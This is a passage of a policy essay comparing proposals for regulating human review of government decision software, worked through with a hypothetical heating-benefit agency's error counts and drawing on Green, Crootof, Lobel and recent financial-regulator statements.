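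Incentives can also distort what reviewers do during the test. Many US states require doctors to consult a database before they prescribe opioids. A program called NarxCare uses such data to score patients' risk. According to Crootof and colleagues, the company behind it insists that the score does not replace a doctor's judgment. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. If doctors seldom overrule the program, an auditor can't tell whether they agree with it or are afraid to overrule it.

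An outside auditor would solve only part of this. The auditor would need to choose the files at random, because an agency that chose them could leave out the awkward ones. The law would also have to protect reviewers from punishment for honest overrides during the test, because fear of punishment would skew the count.

### A fixed rule or a flexible standard?

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which spell out in advance what people must do, and standards, which state an aim and leave its application to someone's judgment. A rule for the heating benefit might forbid officials to override the software on claims that depend only on wages and household size. A standard might require the agency to involve an official wherever this improves its decisions.

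Anyone can check whether the agency has followed the rule, but the rule will do harm if an update makes the software misread payslips. The standard would still be right after the update, but an agency that had never tested its officials could claim to comply with it, and a court would have little evidence to judge that claim.

As a compromise, the law could set a procedure for deciding where to allow overrides, rather than settling the answer in advance. It could require an auditor to count right and harmful overrides every year in each registered class, and suspend overrides in any class where the harmful ones clearly outnumbered the right ones. This would be almost as easy to enforce as the rule and would adapt almost as well as the standard. Someone would still have to choose the margin and decide what happens when the count is inconclusive.

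### Making the agency justify both the software and the oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. (Lobel and Crootof and colleagues both describe the collection as American, but it includes laws from Argentina, Kenya and much of Europe.)

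| What the documents do | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stress that a person keeps the discretion to decide | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | None of them defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't reliably help |

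Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. This fits much of the research, but it is too strong as a general claim because some bail judges did better than their algorithm. Green's criticism that the policies assume people can do the job, and don't require anyone to check whether they can, is much easier to defend.

The other half of the argument is that human oversight makes bad software easier to adopt. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies that made the system blamed sloppy investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible for the arrest than those who operated it.

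Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult one that may never change a sentence.

Green proposes that an agency be required to get approval, in two stages, before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. Green does not want to remove people and let the software run alone.

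In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data, with stricter standards for higher-stakes decisions.

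| | Decision needs little judgment | Decision needs a lot of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Researchers would test it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the kind of staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that it would improve people's decisions and that people could oversee it. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

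In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before a department uses it. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as US agencies already do when they make regulations.

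This deals with obsolescence better than a one-off mandate would, because the monitoring continues. It also makes the agency's interests visible, although the agency still writes the report. One weakness is the baseline. Where people and the algorithm share a decision, Green asks whether the algorithm improves on what people would do alone. The heating agency's officials pass that test on routine claims, because the software cuts their errors from 480 to 250. But deciding whether officials should be involved at all requires comparing those 250 errors with the 160 that the software makes alone. Green's table would catch this problem only if the agency had already classed routine claims as needing little judgment.

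### Regulating people and machines as one system

Crootof and colleagues argue that once regulators have named the person's role, they should regulate everything that affects whether the person can perform it, including screens, training and working hours. Their proposal draws on lessons from three industries in which American regulators already do this.

- Railways have the most detailed rules. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must give the operator enough warning before action is needed and explain what the system is doing and why. The rules even limit displays to seven colors. Companies must also write down what they have assumed about human performance, so that they can compare it later with what happened.
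- Nuclear regulators tightened their requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed. Applicants for certain reactor permits must now submit a control-room design that reflects the latest research on how people work with machines. The details are in separate guidelines, which run to 563 pages.
- Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can use them effectively. The guidance is more general, probably because a device may end up in a quiet clinic or a moving ambulance.

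The railway requirement to record assumptions is the most useful of these for a benefits agency. If the agency had written "officials will correct more errors than they cause", the audit would have shown that this was true for irregular claims but not for routine ones.

The approach also gives the agency a reason to find out why officials make so many harmful overrides before it removes the officials from the process. Perhaps their screens don't show which payslips the software has read. Even if the agency fixes the problem, human review may not be worth the time it takes. Suppose a new screen cut harmful overrides on routine claims from 130 to 30. Officials would then make ten fewer errors than the software alone, but they would spend about 670 hours a month reviewing claims.

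Crootof and colleagues recognize that regulation this heavy suits industries where failures kill people and may be too expensive elsewhere. They suggest that audits, performance targets or a right to contest decisions may sometimes work better than a person in the loop. They don't say how bad a combined system's results must be before a regulator stops trying to repair it, and the heating agency would keep making 90 unnecessary errors a month during the repairs.

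### A duty to automate

Lobel proposes a duty to automate and a ban on involving people who would make the results worse, which would stop those errors sooner. Lobel points out that the law already expects people to keep up with technology in some fields. Courts may judge a product's safety by the state of the art, and doctors already have a duty to consult prescription databases.

The prescription databases are a worrying precedent because they make doctors fear prosecution if they overrule a high score. A duty to consult software can turn into a duty to obey it before anyone has shown that obeying it is safer. Lobel accepts that a duty to automate would need better ways to compare people with machines, continued monitoring of both, and much more openness than exists today.

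For the heating benefit, the result would depend on the choices Lobel leaves open. If the law treated all claims as one class and required no margin, it would ban officials from every claim, for a total of 460 errors. If it treated routine and irregular claims separately, it would ban officials only from the routine ones, for a total of 390 errors (160 on routine claims and 230 on irregular ones).

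### When there is too much to review

In 2026 financial regulators began to doubt human review for a different reason. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that firms probably won't be able to have a person check everything that AI agents do. These agents could trade or make payments on a customer's behalf. If one made 50,000 payments a day and a person took 30 seconds to check each one, a bank would need more than 50 people to keep up.

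The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has similar concerns. Its June 2026 consultation report proposes 12 practices for using AI responsibly, and the limits of human review at scale shaped the recommendations on oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank and the FSB have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. People in the industry had been telling the Bank much the same since at least February, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026), although their firms would also save money if regulators required less review.

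These officials argue that people can't review everything, not that people make the results worse. Their argument has little force for the heating agency, where about five full-time officials can review every claim. But some of their alternatives could be useful there. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. A benefits agency could similarly stop all automatic refusals if their number doubled overnight, an increase that a person reviewing one claim at a time might never notice.

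### Removing people in stages

An agency can also remove reviewers gradually and decide in advance under what conditions it would bring them back, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals. The heating agency could first have officials review every claim while an auditor counts their overrides. This should last several months, because Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect the system's failures after repeated exposure to it. If officials still made decisions on routine claims worse, the agency would let the software decide those claims alone and have the panel recheck a random 400 of them each month.

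At the software's usual error rate of 2%, the panel would expect to find eight errors. If finding 16 or more brought the officials back, there would be a false alarm less than once in a hundred months. If the software's error rate doubled, the panel would have roughly an even chance of noticing in any one month, and about a 90% chance within three. The panel could detect the problem sooner by rechecking more claims, but that would take more of its time.

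Other triggers could work faster, such as a software update, a jump in successful appeals or a change in the mix of claims, but none of them would prove that officials could do better than the software. Even at double its usual error rate, the software would make 320 errors on routine claims, compared with 480 if officials decided alone. Officials should therefore return only temporarily, as a precaution while the auditor repeats the count, and this depends on their having kept in practice.

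### Who has to prove what?

Given the agency's figures, most of these proposals would take officials off routine claims and keep them on irregular ones. The proposals differ much more when no figures are available, as is usual. The table shows what each would mean for the heating benefit, assuming that officials would handle irregular claims as well as before if they saw no others.

| Proposal | Who must show what | Monthly errors without the figures | Monthly errors with the figures |
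|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The agency must show that the software is suitable and that officials can oversee it | 800, because officials decide alone | 390 or 480 |
| Crootof and colleagues | Designers and the agency must show that officials can do the job they are there for | 800 if the regulator keeps the software out until then, 480 if not | 480 during repairs, then fewer if they work |
| Lobel | Someone must show that the software does better | 800 or 480, depending on what the agency does already | 390 or 460 |
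| Financial regulators | Nobody has to show anything about officials in advance, but the agency's leaders answer for the results | Whatever the leaders choose | Whatever the leaders choose |
| Staged removal | The agency must show that each step is safe before it takes the next | 480, because officials review every claim | 390 |

The two results for Green depend on whether the software counts as trustworthy on irregular claims, where it gets 15% wrong. If it does, officials can use it and the total is 390 errors, but if it doesn't, they have to decide those claims alone and the total rises to 480. Officials alone get 16% of these claims wrong, so judging the software strictly would lead to more errors than judging it leniently.

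The burden of proof also determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Over all claims, the 240 correct overrides and 260 harmful ones don't clearly show whether officials help or harm. The officials would therefore stay if their critics had to prove harm, but would be removed if the agency had to prove that they help. A legislature that assigned the burden without considering this could unintentionally settle many cases.

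Whoever carries the burden of proof needs access to the evidence. The agency has the software's outputs, the officials' decisions and the claimants' files, and it can pay a panel to recheck them. A claimant who thinks an official wrongly overrode the software has only their own file, and perhaps not all of it. Claimants could therefore rarely prove that reviewers do harm or that they help, so a law that required them to prove either would protect almost any reviewer or software from challenge.
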